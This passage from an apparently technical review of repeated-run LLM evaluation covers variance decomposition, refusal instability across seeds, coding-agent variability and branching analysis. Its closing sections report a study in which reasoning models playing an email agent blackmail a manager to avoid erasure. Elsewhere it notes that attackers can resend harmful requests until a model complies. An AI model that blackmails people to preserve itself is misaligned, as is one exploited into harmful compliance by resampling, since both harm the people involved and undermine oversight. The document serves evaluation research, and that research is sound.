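Much of this decline probably comes from their formula, which estimates the between-question variance from the spread of the questions' average scores. Those averages include random variation, $\sigma_w^2/T$, which makes the questions look more different than they are when $T$ is small. If the 64-run value for GPT-4o on Level 1 is roughly correct, this effect alone would produce an estimate of 0.64 at two runs and 0.58 at eight, close to what they found. On Level 3 it would produce 0.48 at two runs, somewhat more than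 the reported 0.43. Subtracting $\sigma_w^2/T$ removes the bias, so evaluators who make that correction may need fewer runs than Mustahsan and colleagues suggest. They would still need enough questions, and Level 3 has only 26.

The ICC is also easy to misread as a measure of consistency. Mustahsan and colleagues take the rise on Level 3, from 0.304 for GPT-4o to 0.629 for GPT-5, to mean that GPT-5 is more consistent. But their figures imply that GPT-5's within-question variance was about 0.09, against 0.04 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's results were more uniform because it failed nearly every time, with an accuracy of 6.6%. Its ICC was low because the questions hardly differed in difficulty for it. Evaluators should therefore report the within-input variance as well, as Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend. That variance can include more than the agent's behaviour. For example, they counted timeouts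 as wrong answers and did not formally check whether their judge, another language model, was consistent.

### Separating resampling from wording, model and language

Evaluators often want to know whether rerunning a prompt changes the result more than rewording it or switching models does. They can answer this by splitting the variance further. *Brittlebench* (2026), for instance, divides it into parts due to the test item, the wording and the run.

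Each combination of model and prompt needs several runs to show whether an unusual result is chance or that model's particular reaction to that prompt. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) collected 100 answers for every combination of 12 models and 10 prompts. Each prompt asked for uses for a plastic bottle. The researchers counted the ideas and used an automated system to score their originality.

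| Source of variation | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model and prompt in combination | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

In the same 12,000 answers, rewording the prompt changed originality much more than rerunning it did, but the reverse was true for the number of ideas, so neither matters more in general. The percentages also depend on which prompts the researchers chose. Some differed only in phrasing or spelling mistakes, while others told the model to adopt a creative persona. With fewer persona prompts, the prompt's share would probably have been smaller.

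Żatuchin (2026), in *Query Language Sensitivity in Automated Sentiment Scores of LLM Responses*, shows how hard it can be to isolate the effect of resampling. He used a program to score the tone of 12,933 answers about 20 brands, in eight languages and from three providers. An earlier version of the paper estimated the effects of repeats and wording and recommended how to divide a fixed number of queries between them, but the revised version removes those results. Only three of the 15 prompts had repeated runs, and they asked for different things (a description, a list of strengths and weaknesses, and a recommendation), so comparing them couldn't measure the effect of wording. The advice on dividing queries also extrapolated beyond those three prompts without any measure of uncertainty.

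Language accounts for 26.5% of the variance and brand for 1.5%. Another 69% is a residual that combines repeat noise with every interaction between brand, language, provider and prompt, and Żatuchin warns against reading it as pure noise. The language share falls to 5.1% when he leaves out English, which received 591 of the 668 negative scores. English was also the only one of the eight languages in the scoring program's documented tone-training data, so the difference between English and the other languages may come from the scoring rather than the answers. Żatuchin works for a company that sells measurements of how models describe brands.

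Varying one thing at a time avoids some of these problems. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) measured the spread over 10 seeds with the wording fixed, and separately the spread over 30 wordings at temperature 0. When a model refused so often that fewer than two valid answers remained, the study recorded its variation as undefined rather than zero, because a zero would have made refusal look like a perfectly stable opinion.

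*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) explains that averaging over more inputs, wordings and runs reduces the variation due to each of them. Even when the sources of variation have been cleanly separated, more data won't remove the effect of the choice of model, temperature and scoring method, because it is the same for all the runs in a design. Evaluators have to test alternatives and report how much the result changes.

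### When runs vary more than the binomial predicts

Suppose an agent has an average success rate of 50% and evaluators run each task four times. If every task had a success rate of exactly 50%, the binomial distribution would predict four successes or four failures on 12.5% of tasks. If the evaluators see all successes or all failures on 40% of tasks, the counts are overdispersed, meaning that they vary more than the binomial predicts.

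The usual remedy is the beta-binomial distribution. Each task has its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1) with mean $p$ and a concentration $\kappa$. The count across a task's runs is then binomial with that rate. When $\kappa$ is large, all the rates are close to $p$ and the distribution of counts is almost binomial. When $\kappa$ is small, many rates are near 0 or 1. With $p = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 2$, every rate is equally likely, and so is every count from 0 to 4, which gives the 40% in the example.

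The ICC in this model is $\rho = 1/(\kappa+1)$. The variance of an observed rate over $T$ runs, which *The Difference Between "Replicable" and "Not Replicable" Is Not Itself Scientifically Replicable* (2026) derives for scientific experiments in general, is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{T}\,[1 + (T-1)\rho]$$

The fraction is the ordinary binomial variance, and the bracket is the factor by which correlation between runs inflates it.

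Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, apply this to language model benchmarks. They start from the Rasch model used in educational testing, which gives each agent an ability and each task a difficulty and predicts the success rate from the difference between them. They then replace the binomial with a beta-binomial that has a single $\kappa$ for the whole benchmark. The beta-binomial version fits the results markedly better on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, and Toolathlon, a benchmark for agents. The ranking of agents is almost unchanged, but standard methods substantially underestimate the uncertainty, so a gap between two agents may be less reliable than it looks.

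Buran and Čadek also contributed to a study that writes out a similar model in full. Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026), in *HoF-Bench*, had ten small models look for 95 known software vulnerabilities, with four identical passes in each of two conditions. When a model found a vulnerability at all, 62% of the time it did so in only one, two or three of the four passes. Yet passes agreed more often than the binomial version of the model predicted, and the beta-binomial fitted better by more than seven standard errors. (The paper describes a small $\kappa$ as meaning less agreement between passes, but its formula implies more.)

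Counts from independent runs on a single input under fixed conditions follow the binomial distribution exactly, so any overdispersion must have another source. The model's prediction for a task may be wrong, for example because an agent that is weak overall happens to be good at that kind of task. The runs may also have influenced each other or shared some temporary condition. One group of four runs per task can't distinguish these explanations. Several groups run on different days could, because only a temporary condition would make a task's rate change from group to group.

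Evaluators can also use the beta distribution to estimate pass^k when they have fewer than $k$ runs per input. Tironi and colleagues fit a mixture of beta distributions to all the inputs at once and calculate pass^k from the fitted curve. They tested the method on 104 combinations of model and benchmark, with 80 recorded runs per task. When they used only ten of those runs per task, their estimates of the chance of 60 successes in a row were off by 4.9 percentage points on average, compared with 12.0 when they used the observed success rates directly. The estimates are still imprecise when there are few inputs. With 30 tasks and five runs each, the 95% intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. They recommend the ordinary unbiased count whenever there are at least $k$ runs per input.

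### What makes runs dependent

The bounds in the earlier table assume independent runs. Suppose evaluators ran five batches of 20, each on its own server, and saw no events in the 100 runs. If some temporary condition on the server decided the outcome for a whole batch, the evaluators would have only five independent observations, and the bound would be 45% instead of 3%. Even a correlation of 0.1 within batches would raise the bound from 3% to about 5% under the beta-binomial model.

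Leftover files, stored answers, overloaded machines and reused seeds can all cause such a correlation. On a deterministic engine, 100 runs that cycle through five seeds give only five independent observations, and any number of runs at temperature 0 gives only one.

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), Żatuchin's protocol for auditing brand recommendations, warns that changes to a model's version or behaviour over time can look like noise in data from a single snapshot, and says that auditors must test for this systematic drift. Evaluators can guard against it by mixing the order of conditions, spreading runs over several days and comparing the rate in each batch. If the batches differ by more than binomial variation would explain, they should compute the interval from the batch averages, treating each batch as one observation.

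The binomial interval also assumes that the evaluators chose the number of runs in advance. Someone who runs a prompt until it produces a harmful answer, then reports one event in however many runs it took, will overstate the rate on average. For a behaviour with a true rate of 1%, the reported rates would average about 4.7%, because searches that succeed early produce very high rates.

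## Experiments that repeat the same input many times

### Refusals that change between runs

Refusals are easy to test repeatedly because each run needs only one short answer and a label. In *The Instability of Safety*, released in December 2025 and revised in October 2026, Erik Larsen tested four small open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B. He took 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, without the extra text that attackers add to get around safety training. Each model answered each request at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1, with the same five recorded seeds at each temperature, giving 20 answers per request from each model and 70,080 in total. A judge labelled every answer "refuse", "partial" or "comply".

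Larsen's stability index is the fraction of a request's 20 labels that match the most common label. One request for copyrighted material drew two refusals, 11 partial answers and seven full ones, so its index is 11/20, or 0.55. He calls a request unstable if its index is below 0.8, and says it flipped if its labels are not all the same. Between 18% and 28% of requests flipped, depending on the model.

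| Model | Flips over five seeds, temperature 0 | Flips over five seeds, temperature 1 | Flips over all 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

The last column is higher partly because it mixes temperatures and partly because 20 answers give more chances for a flip than five. A request that gets an unusual label 5% of the time would flip in 23% of sets of five runs and 64% of sets of 20, so a flip rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number of runs.

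Many of the flips were small. In a closer analysis of Llama with a different judge, 32% of requests flipped, but more than half of those got the same label in at least 16 of the 20 answers. If partial answers count as refusals, so that a request flips only when it gets full help in some runs but not in others, the average flip rate across the four models falls from 24.9% to 11.4%.

A flip rate also doesn't measure how many harmful answers a company's users will receive. For that reason, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* criticises studies of this kind as largely descriptive. In Larsen's data, flips were generally most common at temperature 1, but full compliance was rarest there, perhaps because the answers became less coherent.

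Repetition helps an attacker. Larsen found 454 combinations of model and request, about 13% of the total, in which the model fully complied at least once in 20 runs. For half of these, an attacker who kept resending the request would need two attempts or fewer on average. But the 454 include requests that the models answered most of the time, and exclude any where compliance was too rare to appear in those runs.

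The flips were concentrated in certain subjects. Of the 112 requests about copyrighted material, 89.3% were unstable, with a mean index of 0.57. Of the hacking requests, 22% were unstable. None of the 15 self-harm requests was unstable, and their mean index was 0.99. Larsen suggests that safety training is clear about self-harm but unclear about whether reproducing a copyrighted text is harmful. Another possible reason is that a small model may agree to supply song lyrics but get them wrong, and the judge must then decide whether it complied.

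The copyright requests probably account for most of the instability. They contributed about 100 unstable requests, and there were only about 125 in total in the closer analysis of Llama. The self-harm result is uncertain, because zero cases out of 15 is consistent with a true share of up to 18%. Larsen assigned the subjects afterwards by keyword search, so some requests may be in the wrong group.

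For Llama, a single answer matched the majority label of the full set for 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Larsen therefore recommends one run per request at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. This is reasonable for estimating what a model usually does, but for safety the minority label may be the important one. If a model refuses a request 16 times and complies four times, an evaluator who sees only one refusal has the majority label but misses the 20% of answers that were harmful.

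### How much of the variation comes from the judge

A flip is a change of label, so a judge can cause one even when the model's behaviour stays the same. Larsen used Claude 3.5 Haiku to judge all four models and Llama 3.1 70B to judge two of them as well. For the same Llama 3.1 8B answers, the flip rate was 32% when Llama 70B judged them and 27.3% when Haiku did.

The two judges gave the same label to 89.1% of the 35,005 answers that both had labelled. Most of those were plain refusals, which are easy to agree on. At least one judge chose "comply" for 3,453 answers, but both did so for only 1,417 of them. Haiku was usually the stricter judge. It labelled as partial or full compliance 2,520 answers that Llama 70B had labelled as refusals, while the reverse happened for only 203. The rate of full compliance was 8.3% under Haiku and 5.6% under Llama 70B. This relative difference is much larger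 than the one in the flip rates.

When Larsen kept only the answers on which the judges agreed, the flip rate for the two models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. He warns against treating the difference as the judges' contribution to the flip rate, because removing contested answers also removes responses that really were borderline.

A cleaner test uses only requests whose five answers at temperature 0 were byte-for-byte identical, so any change of label must come from the judge, Haiku. Haiku changed its label on one of 643 such requests for Llama and on nine of 154 for Qwen 2.5. If it were equally inconsistent on all 876 Qwen requests, it would have caused about 51 of the 81 flips recorded for that model at temperature 0. Larsen left Haiku at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed to the inconsistency.

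More capable judges still vary when given the same input again. In *CatchBench* (2026), models read the records of 126 agent runs and tried to name the step that had gone wrong. Claude Opus 5 did this twice and scored 45.2% both times, but it named a different step in nine of the records. GPT-6 Astra's two attempts differed on six.

The wording of the judge's instructions is another possible source of variation. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared five wordings on three datasets with human ratings. No wording was best on all three, and the correlation with the human ratings differed by at most 0.02, so the choice of wording had little effect on a judge's average quality. Studies of flips should still keep the wording fixed, because flips depend on individual labels.

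### Coding agents

Automated tests can replace the judge when an agent repairs software. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems reported in real software projects. They tested three open models: Qwen3-32B, a version of it trained for coding called DeepSWE-preview, and the much larger Devstral-2. They ran each model in two scaffolds, programs that carry out the model's commands and return the results. The scaffolds were their own minimal nano-agent and R2E-Gym, which has more features and was used to train DeepSWE-preview. Using two temperatures for each model gave 12 configurations, and ten rounds of the 500 tasks in each gave 60,000 runs.

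The best and worst of ten rounds differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The widest gap appeared at temperature 0, where Devstral-2 solved 60.6% of tasks in one round and 66.6% in another. Setting the temperature to 0 didn't reduce the standard deviation in any of the six combinations of model and scaffold, since rounding differences were enough to make runs diverge. DeepSWE with nano-agent also solved fewer tasks at temperature 0 (20.4%) than at temperature 1 (31.4%), while Devstral-2 scored about the same at both of its temperature settings.

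Ordinary sampling would produce gaps of this size. If the results of the 500 tasks are independent, the standard deviation of a round's score can't be more than 2.2 points. The observed standard deviations were between 0.7 and 1.8 points. In ten rounds, the best score is typically about three standard deviations above the worst, which accounts for most of the reported range. On a benchmark with 50 similar tasks, the scores would vary about three times as much. The range of 2.2 to 6.0 points therefore describes ten rounds of this benchmark, and the range on other tests of agents could be much smaller or larger.

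Still, many published improvements are no bigger than this. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate how many rounds each of two agents needs before a real difference of $\Delta$ points will show up 80% of the time, using the usual 5% significance level:

$$n = 2\left(\frac{(1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

At the median standard deviation, $\sigma = 1.5$, detecting a two-point difference between agents takes nine rounds per agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes 36. Repeating the rounds shows which agent is better on these 500 tasks, but not which is better on other tasks.

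The results over five attempts show how many tasks an agent solves only some of the time. The table below gives measured figures for DeepSWE with R2E-Gym at temperature 1 and for Devstral-2 with nano-agent at temperature 0.2. The other two rows give calculated figures for comparison.

| | Pass@1 | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, measured | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Devstral-2, measured | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% |
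| If every task had a 34.4% success rate | 34.4% | 87.9% | 0.5% |
| If 34.4% of tasks always succeeded and the rest always failed | 34.4% | 34.4% | 34.4% |

In five attempts, DeepSWE would solve about 15% of tasks every time, fail on 47% every time, and have mixed results on the remaining 37%. For Devstral-2, the share with mixed results is 27%.

Changing the scaffold had a bigger effect than rerunning the same one. At temperature 0, Devstral-2 solved 63.8% of tasks on average with nano-agent and 35.4% with R2E-Gym, a difference that repeated runs with only one scaffold would not have revealed.

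### Where runs separate

Bjarnason and colleagues also compared pairs of runs token by token. With nano-agent, DeepSWE's runs first differed at a median token position of 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were 9 and 32. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and the median point of divergence was within the first 1%.

In one example, Qwen3-32B had to add a function to Django, a framework for building websites. Two runs at temperature 0 were identical for 93 tokens. Then the first continued with "Let me search" and the second with "Let me check". In the first run, the model guessed which file it needed and searched only there, while in the second it searched the whole directory. It found the right file both times, but in the first run it inserted its code in the wrong place and broke the program. In the second, it read more of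 the surrounding code and succeeded.

Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that small early differences grow into different strategies. This is plausible, but the example doesn't show that the word "search" caused the failure. The two phrases mean nearly the same thing, and the first run could have recovered when it opened the file.

We should also expect the first difference between two runs to come early, whether or not it matters. If two runs had a 13% chance of choosing different tokens at each position, about half of pairs would have diverged by the fifth token. Most of those differences could be harmless changes of phrasing. To measure the effect of one difference, researchers would have to generate many new endings from each version and compare how often the endings succeed.

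### Which parts of an agent's behaviour stay the same

Comparing actions avoids counting every change of phrasing as a change of behaviour. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each performed 19 office tasks ten times at temperature 1, or 1,140 runs in total. The tasks included finding a contact, scheduling a meeting and adding up the value of stock. The tools were simulated and always returned the same result for the same call, so any variation came from the model.

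The study measures two kinds of similarity, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Tool order** compares the lists of tools that two runs called. It counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one list into the other, divides by the length of the longer list and subtracts the result from 1.
- **Arguments** are the values passed to a tool, such as a date or a recipient. The measure takes all the values that either run used at the same step, and finds the fraction that both used.

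Suppose two runs both look up Alice's address and then email her. Their tool order similarity is 1. If the emails have the same recipient and subject but different text, the runs share two of the four distinct values in the email step, so the argument similarity for that step is 0.5.

On average, tool order scored 0.87 and arguments scored 0.69. GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.92 for tool order, while Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.71. The agents' final messages matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

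Some of the gap between agreement on tool order and agreement on arguments comes from how the study measures them. An agent chooses from only ten tools, but it can phrase an email in many ways. If one run makes an extra call, its later steps no longer line up with the other run's, and identical arguments may count as different. Because of this problem, which is acknowledged in the study, 0.69 probably understates how often the arguments agreed.

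Changes in tool order were associated with failure. When a model's tool-order similarity on a task was at least 0.90, it was correct in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% when the similarity was lower. Argument similarity was not significantly related to success. This makes sense if searching for "Alice" or "alice" finds the same contact, while skipping a tool leaves part of the job undone.

The study recommends comparing a production run's first two tool calls with a reference and flagging any difference. Its evidence doesn't quite support this, because consistency and success are associated across tasks, and hard tasks could produce both more variation and more errors. Justifying the check would require evidence that unusual runs fail more often than other runs of the same task.

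Its evidence for early divergence is also weak. In 60% of cases, the first difference between two runs occurred in the first two steps. But the easy tasks averaged 1.9 calls and the hard ones 3.0, so the first two steps made up most of a typical run.

Vague requests produced the most variation. Argument similarity was 0.52 for requests such as "Help me prepare for my meetings tomorrow", compared with 0.72 for clearly specified tasks. The score for tool order was also lower for vague requests, at 0.79 compared with 0.89. Larsen's copyright requests may fit the same pattern, since they are harmful requests for which the right response could reasonably be unclear.

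### Is an invariant choice firmly held?

If an agent makes the same choice in every run of a single prompt, the choice may still depend on the prompt's wording, so the runs don't show that the agent is firmly disposed to make it.

Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, tested four models on factual and mathematical questions. They wrote each question in seven equivalent ways and sampled five answers to each version at temperature 0.7. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, pairs of answers to different wordings were more likely to include one right and one wrong answer than pairs of answers to the same wording. For Qwen 3 8B on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this happened in 17.2% of pairs with different wordings and 6.6% of pairs with the same wording. In the remaining combination, the model answered only about 1% of questions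 correctly, which left little room for variation.

Pass^5, the chance that all five attempts succeed, overstates reliability for people who phrase their requests differently if it is measured on one prompt. When Faghih and colleagues spread five attempts over five wordings, this chance was 0.5 to 11.3 points lower than with five runs of one wording. The chance that at least one would succeed was 1.1 to 9.7 points higher. In the plastic-bottle experiment, however, Haase and colleagues found that resampling affected the number of ideas in an answer more than wording did.

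A model can also be consistent and wrong. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 a table of gene measurements and asked them to choose 20 genes by stated statistical rules. Each model chose the same genes in all ten runs. Gemini's list matched the correct one exactly, but GPT-5.2's shared only about five genes with it, and Claude's shared none. In another version of the task, Claude listed 20 genes per run that weren't in the table.

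Riasat then compared two prompts that asked for a ranked list of 20 genes, one emphasising statistical significance and the other the size of the effect. Gemini's two lists shared only about three genes, although repeating either prompt gave highly stable results. GPT-5.2's lists shared about 17, and Claude's were identical. Riasat recognises that Gemini may simply have followed the change of emphasis. Claude's answers were stable under both repetition and rewording, but that is not evidence of sound reasoning when its choices were wrong.

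Recent models show a similar sensitivity when they analyse data. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, gave agents simulated investment returns and asked whether they could forecast the returns better than the historical average. Liu ran each agent three times on 40 datasets with identical instructions. In another experiment, with 160 different datasets, Liu added one sentence to the instructions saying either that earlier research had found a real signal or that forecasting was very unlikely to work.

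| Model | Two identical runs disagree | "Yes" after sceptical sentence | "Yes" with no added sentence | "Yes" after optimistic sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% | 32% | 46% | 61% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 15% | 19% | 38% | 59% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 20% | 34% | 68% | 87% |

For Opus 5.5, the added sentence must have changed the conclusion on at least 29% of the datasets, more than twice the rate at which identical runs disagreed, though the two experiments used different data. In the wording experiment, some of Terra's models exploited repeated values in the simulated returns. Even under the assumptions least favourable to the effect, Terra's rate of positive conclusions differed by 42 points between the two sentences. Liu's sentences also supplied new information, so they tested more than phrasing. A human analyst might reasonably give some weight to earlier research, but an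 evaluator who repeated only the neutral prompt would not have learned how much these agents depended on that research.

Invariant behaviour may not come from the model. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested how 19 models responded to biological research requests. Five of the models also received a subset of 36 requests under several versions of the standing instructions. Refusal rates varied by no more than 6.7 points for the two Claude models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three.

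This could mean that Claude's refusals are more firmly held, but Weidener and colleagues suspect that the refusals depend on how users access the model. Their evidence is that 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models had the same recorded reason. They think a small set of standard refusals is a more likely explanation than case-by-case reasoning by the model. This evidence is indirect, since training could also teach a model to refuse uniformly. But if a separate filter produces the refusals, the same model could behave differently without it.

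To test whether a model's choice is robust, evaluators need to repeat the runs under several conditions. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026), a study of how Claude Opus 4.8 summarises customer comments, has a suitable design because it combines three prompt wordings with ten runs of each question, so the researchers can compare variation within a wording with variation between wordings. They then keep the wording that gives the most stable themes. That could be a mistake if nobody also checks accuracy, since the most stable wording may make the model consistently wrong.

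In the file-sorting example, 100 runs in which the agent leaves the contracts folder alone show that it reliably follows the rule as written. Evaluators could then rephrase the rule, place it among 20 others, or include a file with the claim that the contracts are out of date. They should also make sure the folder isn't read-only. If the agent still leaves the folder alone across many runs of each version, evaluators have a much better case that it is firmly disposed to protect the folder.

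### Do the results apply to current frontier models?

Larsen leaves open whether larger models flip as often as the ones he tested. They probably flip less often, because newer and larger models have generally been more consistent when researchers repeated the same task. Liu's experiment compared Qwen3-32B, which Bjarnason and colleagues also used, with three commercial models. The results imply that two identical runs of Qwen disagreed about 47% of the time, almost as often as two coin tosses would, while runs of the commercial models disagreed 12% to 20% of the time.

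Some of the instability of open models may come from the software that runs them. In *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), agents extracted values from technical datasheets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 got the same verdict on all 25 claims in every repeat, while a Qwen model got the same verdict on only 13. The cause was a known fault in how the serving software handled Qwen's reasoning mode, which made some runs end without submitting an answer. With reasoning turned off, Qwen passed 25, 24 and 24 claims in three repeats.

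Greater consistency may also just reflect easier tasks, since a model's results can't vary if it solves every problem. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved all 25 problems of one type in each of three runs, while GPT-6 Sol solved 24 of them at least once but only 16 every time. On harder problems, Astra's results would presumably vary too.

Average scores can be steady even when individual answers change. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran each model and prompt five times on exam questions about managing software projects. Across the five runs, the best and worst scores differed by only 0.2 to 1.6 points and the ranking of the models stayed the same, so one run would have been enough to choose between them. These scores don't show how many individual answers changed, because a newly correct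 answer can cancel out a newly wrong one, as happened when Opus 5 judged the agent runs in *CatchBench*.

How much the output varies also depends on which feature researchers measure and which version of a model they use. In *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026), Claude models built the same program several times. The amount of hand-written styling code varied fifteenfold over seven runs of Opus 4.6. Over six runs of Opus 4.7, it varied only 1.4-fold, from 273 to 395 lines, although the scores for how well the program worked still ranged from 39 to 42. A result for one version may therefore not hold for the next.

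There is less evidence about refusals by frontier models. Weidener and colleagues ran each of their 141 main requests five times per model, but they focus on overall refusal rates, which ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%, rather than on flips. They report a temperature of 0.7 for every model, but one of those models, Opus 4.7, rejects non-default temperatures, so it is unclear what temperature applied to its runs. This restriction also means that nobody could repeat Larsen's comparison of temperatures on Opus 4.7.

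Companies can also change a hosted model without notice, which isn't a risk with a saved copy of an open model. The engineering study included 30 problems that were impossible to solve as stated, to test whether models would reject them. Claude Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30 in three runs. In a later run it rejected only 12, while the results for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5.5 changed very little. The results don't show whether the service had changed or whether Opus 5 varied more than the first three runs suggested.

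Something that affected the whole set of calls, such as a change to the model or to how the company was running it, is a more likely explanation than independent variation on each problem. Opus 5 had rejected 87% of the problems in the earlier runs, and at that rate it would almost never reject as few as 12 out of 30 by chance.

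## Experiments that restart a run from the middle

Repeating a whole run shows how often an outcome occurs, but not which step led to it, because complete runs differ in too many ways. Researchers can instead keep one run up to a chosen sentence, generate many continuations from there, and compare their outcomes with those of continuations from a neighbouring point. This technique is called branching, and each continuation is called a branch.

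### A jump from 10% to 70%

Suppose the evaluators want to explain the file-sorting run in which the agent deleted the archive folder. Halfway through, the agent wrote, "The archive is only a backup of the project folders." The evaluators restore the files to their state at that moment, then generate 100 continuations from just before the sentence and 100 from just after it. The agent deletes the archive in 10 of the first set (95% interval 6% to 17%) and 70 of the second (60% to 78%), so chance can't explain the gap.

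Both sets of runs have the same prompt, files and history, and differ only in whether the sentence is already there. The evaluators can therefore conclude that writing the sentence at this point raised the chance of deletion by about 60 percentage points, compared with whatever the agent would typically have written next. They couldn't conclude this from counts over complete runs, because runs that contain the sentence may have differed from the others in many ways before it appeared.

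The comparison is with the agent's usual behaviour, which can include the same idea. Suppose eight of the first 100 continuations begin with the idea in other words, and six of those end in deletion. Only four of the other 92 do, so the idea raises the rate of deletion from about 4% to 70%. But if the agent wrote the sentence in every continuation, the rates before and after it would be equal, even if the deletion depended completely on that sentence.

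The jump doesn't show that the agent's stated reason was its real one. The sentence might matter because it describes the archive as a backup, or just because it mentions the archive. The jump also doesn't show that the sentence matters in other runs. The evaluators chose this run because it ended in deletion, so some steps had to raise the rate from about 1% at the start to 100% at the end.

Testing every sentence also produces false alarms, just as searching transcripts for invariant features does. To reduce them, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, assume that the rate stays constant over stretches of a run and look for the points where it shifts. They set the method to give a false alarm in only about 2% of runs with no real change. With 50 continuations per step, they found that fewer than 2% of the steps in one small model's mathematical reasoning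 clearly changed the chance of reaching its final answer by more than 10 percentage points.

### Branching in a blackmail scenario

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) used branching to test whether the reasons a model writes down lead to its actions. In its scenario, adapted from one by Anthropic, the model plays Alex, an AI agent that handles a company's email. The emails reveal that a manager, Kyle Johnson, will erase Alex in a few minutes, that only he can stop this, and that he is having an affair. The model can reason in a private scratchpad before it replies.

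The experiment used four open reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering: two versions of Qwen, a version of Llama called Nemotron, and DeepSeek-R1. It used 20 runs from each model that led to blackmail, with 100 continuations for each sentence of the reasoning, sampled at a temperature of 0.7. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted the outcomes into six categories: acceptance, professional appeal, deception, whistleblowing, veiled threats and explicit blackmail. It also labelled each sentence by its function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage over Kyle, making a plan, or asserting that Alex must survive.

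To measure a sentence's importance, Macar and colleagues compare the outcomes when the model keeps the sentence with the outcomes when it writes something different in its place. If $Q(a)$ is the rate of outcome $a$ with the sentence and $P(a)$ is the rate without it, the importance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them:

$$\text{importance} = \sum_a P(a)\,\ln\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. In the archive example, with deletion rates of 4% and 70%, it is about 1.

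A replacement counts as different if the similarity between its embedding and the original sentence's embedding is below the median. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a sentence's meaning.

This first measure gave roughly the same importance to every category of sentence. Macar and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to repeat themselves. If someone removes an idea, the model may write it again a few sentences later, so the outcome hardly changes.

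Macar and colleagues therefore introduced a second measure, resilience, which counts how many times an idea returns after resampling. Suppose the evaluators cut the archive run just before "The archive is only a backup" and let the agent continue. The agent later writes "These are just old copies", which is similar enough to count as the same idea. The evaluators cut the run again just before that sentence and resample. This time nothing similar appears, so they stop, and the idea has a resilience of 1. Macar and colleagues then recalculated importance using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

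Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, disappearing after about one to four interventions. Their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, even when the idea stayed out completely. For an outcome that occurs about half the time, this corresponds to a shift of 2 to 4 percentage points. Two sets of 100 continuations from the same distribution would typically differ by more than that, so the effect is indistinguishable from zero.

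Sentences proposing plans, such as an email threatening to expose Kyle's affair, had much more influence. In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues report that sentences about plans and leverage had higher resilience and importance than those about self-preservation.

### Does self-preservation drive the blackmail?

Macar and colleagues suggest that the self-preservation statements are rationalisations that don't cause the blackmail. They also added such statements to the reasoning, with almost no effect. This is more striking because their labelling rules counted a plan that emphasised survival as self-preservation, which should have increased that category's importance.

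However, a statement can fail to change what a model does because the model is already acting on the motive the statement describes. The prompt tells the model that it is about to be erased and asks it to analyse what its situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. After that, writing "I must survive" may add nothing. To test the motive itself, researchers would have to change the scenario, for example by removing the threat of erasure. Macar and colleagues call the result a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether the models are trying to preserve themselves.

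Plans score high on importance partly because of how the measure is defined. If the model never again writes anything resembling a plan to threaten Kyle, it is unlikely to end by threatening him. Continuations that never return to an idea may also differ in other ways, such as being shorter or following a different strategy from early on. The resilience result doesn't depend on the outcome, so it is better evidence that the models kept returning to their plans, though only in a scenario that offers blackmail as an obvious option.

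### Hand-written and resampled edits

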